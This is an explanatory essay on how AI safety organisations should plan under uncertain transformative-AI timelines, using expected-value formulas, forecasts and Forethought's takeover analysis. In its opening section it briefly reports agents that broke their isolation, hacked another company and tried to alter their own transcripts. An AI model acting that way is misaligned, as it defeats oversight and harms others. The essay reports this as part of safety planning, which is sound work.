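# How Far Ahead AI Safety Organisations Should Plan When the Arrival of Transformative AI Is Uncertain

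## What a planning horizon is and why safety teams find it hard to choose one

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Much of it helps only if people are already using the results when such systems arrive, and nobody knows when that will be. Safety organisations therefore have to choose how far ahead to plan. They can assign staff to work that produces usable results in months, years or decades, but they rarely have enough staff for all three.

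A team of ten that can take on only one project might have three options. It could spend six months building a monitoring tool, software that watches AI agents at work inside a company and raises an alarm when they stray from their task. Such a tool is already needed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, whose task was to work in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The team could instead start a research programme on how to tell what goals a trained system really has, which would take five years. Or it could found a new field, with its own students, teachers and senior figures, which would take fifteen.

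Suppose a safety team must choose between building a tool and founding a research field. Only the tool will have helped if AI transforms the world in two years. But if that takes twenty years, hardly anyone will remember the tool, and the team may well wish it had founded the field instead.

### The terms

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work that has since changed its name, did much to popularise the term. Luke Muehlhauser explains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that the funder had in mind a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He adds that most people who read this definition misunderstand it, because the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. Even readers who understand the scale have trouble saying what would count.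 *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) complains that it is far from obvious what it would mean for AI systems, even ones that outperform people in a wide array of jobs, to bring about change that large.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), offers thresholds that are easier to plan around: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These could come years apart, and it may be unclear exactly when each has been reached. Ord compares the problem to hikers climbing towards a cloud, who can plan sensibly for being inside it while they are still on the ground and only start to argue about whether they are in it when the mist surrounds them. He chose thresholds of this kind because work that produces results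 after such a point will probably be seriously disrupted, so most people will want results from their work before then.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of developing better AI systems. Some authors date their scenarios by its arrival instead of by the arrival of transformative AI, but research can be automated to different degrees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities. The company hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

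AI systems might take over AI research shortly before society changes, or long before. Once they do research, they add to the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how fast good ideas get harder to find. Economists express the balance between the growing workforce and these diminishing returns as a number, r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. But other things may well get in the way, since experiments need computing power, training runs take months, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on these points mixed or missing.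 A team whose tool has to be running before AI systems take over the research therefore faces an earlier deadline than a team whose work has to be ready before society changes, but it can't say how much earlier.

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a specified level of AI arrives. People often quote only a single year from it, usually the median, which loses most of the information, including how wide the range is. Ord's distribution, for example, puts 80% of the probability between three and a hundred years away.

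The term "planning horizon" comes from manufacturing and finance. Oracle's *Planning Horizons*, a guide for users of its business software, gives the basic rule that the horizon has to cover the whole lead time. A factory that needs 20 days each for getting raw materials, making components, subassembly and final assembly has to plan at least 80 days ahead. For a safety organisation, the planning horizon is how far ahead its plan relies on work producing results. A short horizon is up to about three years, a medium one is three to ten, and a long one is more than ten. The tool has a short horizon, the research programme a medium one, and the new field a long one.

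The equivalent of the factory's 80 days is the payoff lag, the time from starting a project to its results being in use. People tend to underestimate it because they stop counting when the work is finished. Ord puts the lag for a book at about five years, which includes planning it, winning a contract, writing it, waiting for the publisher, and then waiting another year or more until enough people have read it for it to have an effect. For a research programme, the lag includes hiring people at the start and persuading an AI company to adopt the results at the end.

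A planning horizon is different from the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, publishes for new models, which is a task length. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, fits a curve to show how an AI agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer for people, and reads off the length at which the agent would succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts the model o3 at around 110 minutes of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that this is not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Task length can still affect a payoff lag. If much of the five-year programme consists of experiments that each take a researcher a day or two, AI systems that manage tasks of that length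 could shorten it, but they would do much less to shorten the years it takes a student to become a professor.

### What a project is worth when the date is unknown

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates two things a planner needs to know: how probable each arrival date is, and how much good a given strategy would be expected to do if AI did arrive then. Forethought calls the latter leverage. Put together, they give the expected value of a project:

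$$EV = \sum_{t} P(t) \times L(t), \qquad L(t) = s(t) \times v(t)$$

Here P(t) is the probability that transformative AI arrives at date t, and L(t) is the project's leverage if it does. Leverage combines s(t), the share of the project's results in use by that date, with v(t), the value the full results would have at that date. The team multiplies P(t) by L(t) for each possible date and adds up the products.

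P(t) is simply the timeline, and it is the same for the tool, the programme and the field. A team that comes to expect AI sooner has learned nothing new about the quality of its monitoring tool. What has changed is the weight on the dates by which only the tool would be ready. (This assumes that the team's choice doesn't itself move the date, which is fair for most research, though not for a campaign to slow AI development down.)

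The share in use, s(t), differs greatly between the three projects. For the monitoring tool, it is close to zero for six months and then jumps to nearly all. Parts of the research programme may be in use by the third year if they stand alone, but there may be almost nothing until the end if each result depends on the one before. A new field starts slowly and then compounds. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, ten years before writing, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, a term Ord did not understand. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, who are in demand from many governments. A field can therefore be valuable before its founders consider it complete, though one success is little evidence of how often such attempts fail. Unfinished research can also have value, since *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that future AI researchers could continue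 an incomplete agenda.

The term v(t), the value of the work in use at date t, is the easiest to forget. The monitoring tool fits today's AI agents and the companies that run them. Ord observes that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote, and that by 2035 different companies may lead and a different government will be in office. So the tool might be worth a great deal in 2028 and very little in 2040, even though all of it would still count as "in use" because anyone could run it. Building the tool would still have a lasting benefit, because work aimed at early arrival also builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems later, as Forethought notes. The new field holds its value better because people can change subject more easily than most software can be adapted. The value of any project also depends on how much danger remains at date t and how many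 others are working on it, and specialists disagree about whether these factors favour work aimed at early or late arrival.

Planners sum over all the possible dates, rather than planning only for the most likely one, because even that date may have a low probability. Daniel Kokotajlo is a prominent forecaster of early arrival, but by Ord's reading, his distribution gives the most likely US presidential term a probability of only 35%. On that distribution, a plan that worked only if transformative AI arrived during that term would fail about two times in three.

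A cautious manager might instead choose the project that leaves the least to regret in the worst case. This would often be the five-year programme, because it is a compromise between the extremes. But the rule ignores how probable each case is, so a very unlikely one can decide the choice. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists choosing a plan to minimise regret, instead of to maximise impact, as a common mistake. The five-year programme may still be the right choice for this team, but only if it has the highest expected impact when each case is weighted by its probability.

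### Two ways to get it wrong

Suppose the team founds its field and transformative AI arrives in year six. By then the field has some doctoral students halfway through their theses, a few workshops and a reading list. The people who were expected to become senior enough to advise governments are still junior. The research programme would do little better if AI arrived in year four, because the team would have spent most of the money and perhaps none of the results would have reached anyone. Planning for more time than the team has is the familiar error, and the one people warn against when they talk about short timelines.

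The opposite error is harder to notice while it is happening. Suppose the team believes that AI is about three years away, builds the monitoring tool, and then finds that AI still seems about three years away. It builds another tool. Each decision is defensible on the evidence available at the time. After fifteen years the team has thirty tools, most of them for systems that nobody runs any more. It still has no deep understanding of how to tell what goals an AI system is pursuing, because it never thought it had the five years that research would take.

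Ord describes a mild case of this in himself. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on the risks of human extinction, because he feared that AI might come too soon for it to matter. There was time, and he now thinks the book is one of the best things he has done. He later decided that it was too late to write another, but has since concluded that he gave that argument too much weight. Readers have reason to be a little wary of this story, because people can only look back and say there was time if AI has not yet arrived. More generally, Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would remain the best about half the time after accounting for the uncertainty over AI.

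The two errors also differ in when a team can correct them. Once work has come too late, the team can't correct the error. A team that notices it has been moving from one short project to the next can stop in any year, but the fifteen years required for the new field only start then.

### Why waiting for certainty fails

Ord thinks that keeping to small, short projects until the date becomes clearer and then committing will fail, because the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved until the events are already under way, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. He compares officials who take comfort in the uncertainty to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to town has a 20% chance of erupting within the year, and carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't.

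Recent history partly supports him. Early in 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, much of the field came to expect transformative AI very soon. By the second half of the year, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), forecasts had moved to dates even later than those given before the models appeared. A team that put off its decision in January to see how the year went would have received two strong but conflicting signals.

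Safety teams do have some evidence about timing. Companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI systems do, and some of these figures have risen quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems did 1% of its research and development work on their own in March 2026, with people supervising only in broad outline, and 26% by August. But such figures don't settle when AI will transform the world, which still depends on computing power, training times and whichever tasks prove hard to automate. People close to the work also interpret the evidence differently. The leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over when automated research might accelerate AI progress, and also over whether such an acceleration is possible at all.

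AI companies may also see the decisive evidence first, because they use their newest systems internally before anyone else does. Chan and colleagues warn that a great deal of automation could therefore happen without outsiders noticing. They advise policymakers to prepare in advance and activate the preparations as evidence comes in, because an acceleration of this kind would outpace normal policymaking. A safety team outside those companies is in much the same position. If it waits three years for clearer evidence, the monitoring tool will be ready in three and a half years, the research programme in eight and the new field in eighteen, and the evidence may still be no clearer.

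## The chance that a project pays off before transformative AI arrives

A team that has to choose now needs to estimate whether each project would be in use in time. Ord thinks it should base that estimate on a wide spread of dates, and he would like most people to hold these "broad timelines" instead of arguing about whether timelines are short or long. His own median is 2038 for AI that meets two of his thresholds, the ability to take over and a doubled rate of progress. He gives a 10% chance that such AI arrives within three years of March 2026, when he published his essay, and a 10% chance that it takes more than a hundred years.

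Part of Ord's case is that well-informed people disagree, and have continued to disagree as evidence came in. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who adopts a narrow range of years has to assume that people whose estimates fall outside it are very unlikely to be right. Ord points out that when two equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect the other to see things more clearly half the time. Many of the people who disagree also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

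Ord also observes that forecasters tend to be less certain than their reputations suggest. He reports, for example, Kokotajlo's forecast for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028 and the median is 2030, but the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a smart policymaker hearing this and replying that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this is a pretty good summary of his own view too.

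Forecasts from larger groups are even less precise. In every leading estimate that Epoch AI summarised in 2023, at least 50 years separated the date by which transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving from the date by which it had a 90% chance. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast for artificial general intelligence has fallen from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years, but the community's distribution is still very broad.

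### Why the most likely year is a poor guide

These distributions rise steeply to a peak a few years away and then fall slowly over decades. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo belongs to, attributes the long tail partly to a projected slowdown in the growth of computing power and human labour. If the present rapid growth doesn't produce transformative AI, each further step towards it would probably take longer.

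If a distribution is symmetrical with a single peak, its mode (the most likely year), median (the halfway point) and mean (the average) are the same. If it is lopsided, using each one as a deadline leads to different plans. A team that used Kokotajlo's mode would reject any project longer than about two years, even though he gave only a 27% chance of AI arriving by then. A team that used his median would accept a four-year project and reject a five-year one, as if the chance of finishing in time fell from 100% to zero during 2030.

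The mean would allow much longer projects, but it depends heavily on the dates that forecasters know least about. Kokotajlo put 24% of his probability after January 2037. As a rough illustration, suppose those late arrival dates averaged 2060 and the earlier ones fell in the middle of each US presidential term. The mean would then be 2037. If the late dates averaged 2100 instead, the mean would be 2047, but the median would stay the same.

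Readers of forecasts easily confuse the most likely year with the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called their scenario *AI 2027*, and many media outlets took the title as a precise prediction. Seven months later, the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

### What a project keeps

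A team doesn't need to pick any of these years. It needs the probability that AI arrives after people have started using its results. Suppose that all the value of a project comes on one date, and that the project is worth nothing once transformative AI has arrived. The sum in the previous section then reduces to

$$EV = V \times P(T > c)$$

where V is the value of the finished work, T is the date when transformative AI arrives and c is the date when the results come into use.

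Ord uses the example of a book that takes about five years to pay off. He estimates about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern.

Slow projects are much less likely to pay off in time under Kokotajlo's forecast. By Ord's account, it gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A project that pays off at the end of the current term therefore has a 72% chance of being in time, which falls to 37% at the end of the next term and 24% at the end of the one after that.

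| Results in use by | Chance that AI has not yet arrived | Value it must have, relative to a project due in January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 72% | 1 |
| January 2033 | 37% | 1.9 |
| January 2037 | 24% | 3 |

This calculation relies on a March 2026 forecast that Kokotajlo has since revised, but a team can still use it to judge whether a longer project is worth the risk of finishing too late. A five-year research programme that took another year to set up would finish around January 2033. To justify choosing the programme on these figures, the team would need it to be worth about 1.9 times as much as whatever they could finish by January 2029.

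That is often achievable. Ord says it is not uncommon for someone's best option to be several times better than their second best. Projects that grow by attracting other people can do better still. In 2009, he and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he reckons that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. A multiplier of that size would easily outweigh a 24% chance of being in time, though someone founding an organisation today should also multiply by the chance that it succeeds.

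The comparison between two projects depends only on what happens between their finishing dates. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, projects due in 2029 and 2033 are both too late, so the chance of a 2027 arrival gives the team no reason to prefer either. That chance matters a great deal for the six-month monitoring tool, which could be running by then. A team choosing between the programme and a project half as long should ask how likely transformative AI is to arrive in the four years after January 2029 if it hasn't arrived by then. Kokotajlo's March figures imply a 49% chance.

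They also imply that the odds improve if transformative AI is slow to arrive. If it still hasn't arrived by January 2033, a team starting a four-year project then would have a 65% chance of finishing in time, compared with 51% for a team starting in January 2029.

It makes a difference whose forecast the team uses, though perhaps less than the arguments about timelines would suggest. Ord's median is eight years later than the one he reports for Kokotajlo. For a five-year project starting in March 2026, Ord's forecast leaves 80% of the value and Kokotajlo's leaves somewhere between 37% and 50%. So the gap between them is worth a factor of about two. A team that trusted both equally would count on roughly 60%. (Their definitions differ, so this is a rough comparison.)

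### The forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project's newest forecast is much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published it in November as *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly in response to a report by METR on the pace of work at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters therefore estimate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

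All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development down substantially. This is roughly an AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human team in the world and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This milestone is close to the one in Kokotajlo's March forecast, so the same calculation applies. A project due in January 2028 would keep 35–65% of its value, and one due in January 2029 would keep at most that much. Under the March forecast, the project due in January 2029 kept 72%.

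The forecasters wanted to publish quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would undermine the main conclusions. Others who take the METR report seriously are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

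Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that such forecasts no longer match how AI performs at work. He reports that the length of real internal tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's measurements would predict. He suspects that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to check the answers. His figures come from OpenAI and Google, since Anthropic has not released comparable detail, while METR's estimate is for Anthropic. His figures and METR's estimate also measure different things, so both could be accurate. A company might speed up its research a lot with AI that still fails at long, messy tasks.

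Ord's figures are older than the METR report. When he spoke to Wiblin in July, his median was still 2038, and he said he could not rule out transformative AI arriving within nine months.

A safety team also has to adjust the November numbers itself, because the forecast for the superhuman researcher leaves out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. If the team thinks there is a one in five chance of a slowdown that would delay AI until well after the project's finishing date, a 50% chance that the project finishes too late falls to 40%. People who expect governments or companies to act will make a larger adjustment.

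The date also depends on what the team counts as arrival, since society may change well after AI takes over the research. Ord told Wiblin that even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate who still has to learn how a particular company or newspaper works. He guessed that it might take six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

Ord defended his thresholds after a reader complained that they were vague. He argued that if he used a precise milestone, such as AI that can do 99% of fully remote jobs, he would also have to forecast how that milestone relates to the deadline for having an impact. He would also have to worry about the last 1% of jobs, some of which people may reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons.

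### Where the simple calculation goes wrong

The formula assumes that a project is worth nothing until it is finished. Releasing some of a research programme's results early can change the calculation a lot. Suppose the programme due in January 2033 could have half its value in use by January 2029. On Kokotajlo's March figures, its expected value, as a share of its full value, would be half of 72% plus half of 37%, or about 55%. To match the project due in 2029, the programme would then need to be worth only 1.3 times as much, instead of 1.9 times.

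A team that is unsure when transformative AI will arrive may gain more by reordering a long project to produce some results early than by replacing it with a short one. In the second year, for example, it could publish a method for testing one kind of system and leave the general theory for later. Early releases take time, though, which delays the rest of the project.

The formula also assumes that late work is worthless, whereas Ord expects only that it will be disrupted. If late work kept a fifth of its value, the project due in 2029 would be worth 78% of its full value and the project due in 2033 would be worth 50%, so the later project would have to be about 1.6 times as good to match the earlier one. How much value late work keeps depends on its subject. A method for making AI safe is useless if it is finished after an unsafe system has taken over. Research on how to share the wealth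 that AI creates could be more useful after transformative AI arrives than before, if people are still in charge.

Some work has to be finished well before transformative AI arrives. thezvi distinguishes the date when AI gains a given capability from the "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer make a practical difference. For example, a better method of training or supervising a transformative system may come too late if companies have already settled on their methods, even though the system doesn't exist yet.

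The third simplification is a fixed finishing date. When projects miss their date, they nearly always finish late. A commenter on Ord's essay described a project whose steps add up to four months on paper, but for which an honest estimate would be six, because the steps leave out delays. The same commenter thought *AI 2027* resembled the four-month version, because nothing unexpected gets in the way. Comparing a step-by-step plan for a project with a median forecast for AI would therefore make the project look more likely to finish in time than it is, since only the forecast includes delays.

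Overruns reduce a project's chance of finishing in time most when it is due just before the years in which transformative AI is most likely to arrive. On Kokotajlo's March figures, a project due in January 2029 has a 72% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. If the project has a one in three chance of slipping by four years, that falls to 60%. A slip from January 2033 to January 2037 makes less difference, because Kokotajlo put the chance of arrival in those four years at only 13%.

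Together, these corrections mostly make medium-length work look more valuable than the simple formula suggests, as long as the team can release results along the way. They add much less to the estimated value of a programme whose value comes at the end and which has to be in use before AI systems take over the research.

### The case for a narrower distribution

Some people in the field think Ord defers too much to those who disagree. Another commenter on his essay gave a 25% chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. Considering other experts' views widened the commenter's distribution a little and moved its median a little later, but also raised the probability of very early arrival, so it hardly affected what to do. The commenter thought the arguments for this view were good but admitted they were neither clear-cut nor easy for others to check.

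Even with these numbers, a five-year project keeps half its value. It would have to be worth 1.5 times as much as a two-and-a-half-year project, which is a lower threshold than the one from Kokotajlo's presidential terms. The commenter still concluded that most people should focus on short timelines, but this relied heavily on the further claim that work does more good in worlds where AI comes early.

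Lifland and colleagues offer a different argument, that many methods give similar answers. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, points to a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated points to late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. A fuller model that includes AI's effect on its own development gives a median of February 2027 when the forecasters keep only the runs that match METR's estimate.

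This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods are not independent. They mostly extend trends from a short recent period, and several rely on METR's estimate or on what people at AI companies report about their own productivity. If the recent acceleration turned out to be temporary, or the reports too optimistic, many of the answers would shift in the same direction.

The group's record also gives some support to Ord. Less than three months before the November update, even its most aggressive forecast gave AI less than a 4% chance of speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more by November. If METR is right, careful people with a detailed model had been too confident about something a few months away. In this case AI was moving faster than they thought, so a team could reasonably give more weight to early dates, but it is hard to see why the team should also become more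 confident that it knows the date.

Some of the uncertainty is about the forecasting methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that their earlier approach relied on METR's task lengths even though nobody knew what length would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite length would. They preferred a newer method that measures how much AI speeds up software engineers. Replacing a bad method is sensible, but it is also a reason to expect that the next one will have problems nobody has noticed yet.

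Ord's argument from disagreement has limits too. It works best if the people who disagree are about equally well informed, and staff at AI companies can see systems that outsiders can't. Some of the very wide distributions he cites date from 2023, before much of the progress that forecasters now argue about. A team also can't work out from disagreement alone where to put the middle of its distribution, so someone can accept Ord's case for a wide distribution and still think that 2028 is more likely than 2038.

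The width of the forecast matters most for long projects, because they pay off only if transformative AI arrives late. Suppose a team accepted Kokotajlo's March forecast but thought it gave late dates too much probability, and cut the 24% after January 2037 to 5% by moving the rest into the term that ends in January 2033. A project due in 2029 would still have a 72% chance of being in time. The chance for a project due in 2033 would fall from 37% to 18%, so it would have to be worth four times as much as the 2029 project, instead of 1.9 times. A project due in 2037 would have to be worth more than fourteen times as much as the 2029 project.

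## Whether work aimed at short, medium or long timelines does more good

On Kokotajlo's March figures, a project due in January 2033 is about half as likely to be in time as one due in January 2029. That wouldn't settle the choice between them if safety work did three times as much good, or a third as much, when AI arrives late as when it arrives early. In *What timelines to act on*, the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney observes that people have paid far less attention to this question than to when AI will arrive, and he lists the main considerations on each side.

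### Reasons to aim early and reasons to aim late

The best-known reason for focusing on short timelines is that few people will have had the chance to help. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, most of the people who can affect how it goes are already at work, so each of them can make a large difference. By 2045, governments and companies would have had two decades to notice the dangers, and they may deal with many of them whether or not a particular safety team exists.

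The field's growth makes each person count for less, but it also gives the field more to work with. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies some of the field's money and staff, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, the community would be two to six times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027. Whether a team gains from this depends on whether it grows too. If each doubling of the field's total resources reduces risk by the same amount, a team that keeps its share of the total would do about as much good in 2035 as in 2027, while a team that stays at ten people as the field triples would do a third as much.

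Planning for short timelines also means planning for a world much like today's, with companies and methods that the team already knows. If transformative AI comes after a long slump, from some technique other than large language models, it is hard to say what anyone should do about it now. Forethought adds that people in AI safety have unusually good access to the leading companies, where many of them work. They would probably lose some of that access if a government took over development or China took the lead.

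In favour of planning for longer timelines, Delaney points out that many people in the field are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. They should also know more by then, since researchers have studied some plausible dangers, such as AI-assisted coups, in depth only in the last few years. Institutions would have longer to respond, and some international agreements may require many steps in sequence. Delaney also suggests that the Trump administration may be unusually unlikely to listen to calls for safety regulation, in which case policy work might achieve more if AI arrives after that administration has left office.

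Delaney finds the reasons for aiming early slightly stronger, partly because a team can switch from short projects to long ones more easily than the reverse. He suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which transformative AI has a 30% chance of having arrived, though he admits that this is very simplistic. That date falls in early 2029 on Kokotajlo's March forecast and in the early or mid-2030s on Ord's, so one person following the advice could plan for a short horizon and another for a medium one.

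### How the level of risk changes the answer

AI is probably more dangerous if it arrives soon, because people will have had less time to prepare. Whether safety teams should therefore focus on short timelines depends on how dangerous they think AI is overall.

Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will find much of the danger in scenarios where AI arrives early. Delaney calls working on these scenarios "firefighting", and suggests that the median catastrophe might come at the 20th percentile of such a person's timeline. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may instead focus on late arrival, because if humanity does survive, it will probably be because AI took a long time to arrive, and those are the worlds where extra work could make the difference. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", a card-game term for playing as if the one card that could save a losing hand is coming.

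He connects the pessimist's case with a logistic success curve. On this S-shaped curve, a given improvement in humanity's preparations raises the chance of success most when that chance is near 50%, and hardly at all when it is near zero or 100%:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad \Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta x$$

Here p is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and x is how well prepared humanity is. Suppose three people are considering a piece of work that would raise a 50% chance of success to about 52.5%.

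| Risk if AI arrives early | Risk if AI arrives late | Risk reduction if early | Risk reduction if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 1.6 points | 0.2 points |
| 60% | 40% | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 99% | 80% | 0.1 points | 1.6 points |

All three think early arrival is more dangerous, but the optimist in the first row would do about eight times as much good by aiming early, and the pessimist in the last row about sixteen times as much by aiming late. This argument gives the person in the middle no reason to prefer either. Nobody has measured the curve, and a team's work may well improve preparations by different amounts at different dates. Still, two people with identical timelines can disagree about which scenario to work on without either being mistaken.

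The pessimist could also try to delay AI instead of preparing for it. One commenter on Ord's essay thinks the field does too little to delay AI, because safety research is less likely to succeed the sooner AI arrives.

### Three dates for automated AI research

The comparison so far has covered how much a team can reduce the risk of catastrophe. In their January 2026 note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill say they think a team also has to ask how good the future would be if it succeeded. They compare three scenarios, in which companies or governments fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

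In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops transformative AI first. Better software then drives very fast progress, which could give one company or government a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Few industries outside software have adopted much AI, and there are no binding international agreements. The AI safety community is rich from its investments in AI companies but can't spend most of the money in time.

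In 2035, the United States will probably still lead, but today's companies may have fallen behind, and China has a substantial chance of being ahead, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. People will have had a decade to get used to AI at about the level of early 2026. In 2045, the two countries are equally likely to lead. Progress after automation will probably be slower still, so there may be a long period in which people can use human-level AI systems and keep them under control. The safety community will have had twenty more years to learn and save, though it may struggle to spend its money well if the field is crowded or most of the important work is happening in China.

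A detailed plan that uses existing safety techniques is most useful if transformative AI arrives in 2027. Reaching out to high-school students, supporting politicians running for junior offices and building a strong AI safety community in China are useful only if it arrives later.

### Preventing takeover and improving what follows

Forethought separates work that reduces the risk of AI taking over from work that improves the future if it doesn't. The first is "takeover impact" and the second "trajectory impact". The newsletter edition of the note, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, expresses their sum as

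$$\Delta EV = (P_x-P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x-K_b)$$

where P is the chance of avoiding AI takeover and K is the value of the future if people do avoid it. K runs from 0, which is as bad as a takeover, to 1, the best achievable future. The subscript b marks what would happen by default and x what would happen if the team acted. The team works out the sum separately for each arrival date.

Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% and K, the value of the future if takeover is avoided, is 0.27. A project that raises the chance to 71% adds 0.01 × 0.27, or 0.0027, to expected value. A project that instead raises K to 0.28 adds 0.70 × 0.01, or 0.007. Preventing takeover is therefore worth more when the future without takeover would be good, and improving that future is worth more when humanity is likely to reach it. The two kinds of work may also be best done at different times.

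### What the future would be worth at each date

To estimate the default value of K, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible one. Each then guesses the probabilities of four things such a future requires and multiplies those probabilities. Each probability is conditional on people having avoided AI takeover and the failures in the rows above.

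| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or aggregation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
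| Published multiplier | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product of the four rows | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.0436 | 0.0681 | 0.0420 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor gives China a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of a decisive advantage at the three dates, and thinks about half of those cases would end in extreme concentration, which contributes 5, 15 and 25 percentage points of risk. For the United States, she multiplies the chance of dominance (85%, 55%, 35%) by the chance of a coup (22%, 10%, 7%), which contributes about 19, 5.5 and 2.5 points. The total is lowest in 2035, when a coup in the United States is less likely than at the first date and China is less likely to lead than at the last.

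The second row covers wars and engineered pandemics, which become slightly more likely the longer the dangerous period before superintelligence lasts. This row makes little difference to the result.

The third row covers whether enough people with power have values that would lead to a very good outcome if they thought them through. MacAskill's figures are much lower here because he gives some weight to the idea that only people already sympathetic to broadly utilitarian values would qualify. He thinks such people are most likely to hold power if AI arrives in 2035 and least likely if it arrives in 2045, so his figures in this row vary more by date than Taylor's do.

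The last row includes people fixing their values too early, AI-made propaganda changing what they care about, and groups with different values failing to make deals that would suit them all. Both estimators expect 2035 to go best. But MacAskill is especially unsure about this row, and considers the possibility that ideas spread by advanced AI would be so harmful that only a state with tight control of information could protect people from them. That would favour worlds led by China, contrary to most of the other estimates.

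Taylor's published figure for 2045 is 0.14, but her own entries multiply to about 0.157. MacAskill's 2045 figure is also slightly off. Correcting them doesn't change the order of the dates, and 2035 is still best for both Taylor and MacAskill, but it does change 2035's lead over 2045. With the published multipliers, a team would need to reduce takeover risk by 58–93% more in 2045 than in 2035 to prefer the later date. With the corrected ones, the range is 62–75%. Taylor's case against late arrival is therefore weaker than the note suggests. MacAskill's figures for 2027 and 2045 are within 4% of each other, which is too close to matter for guesses of this kind.

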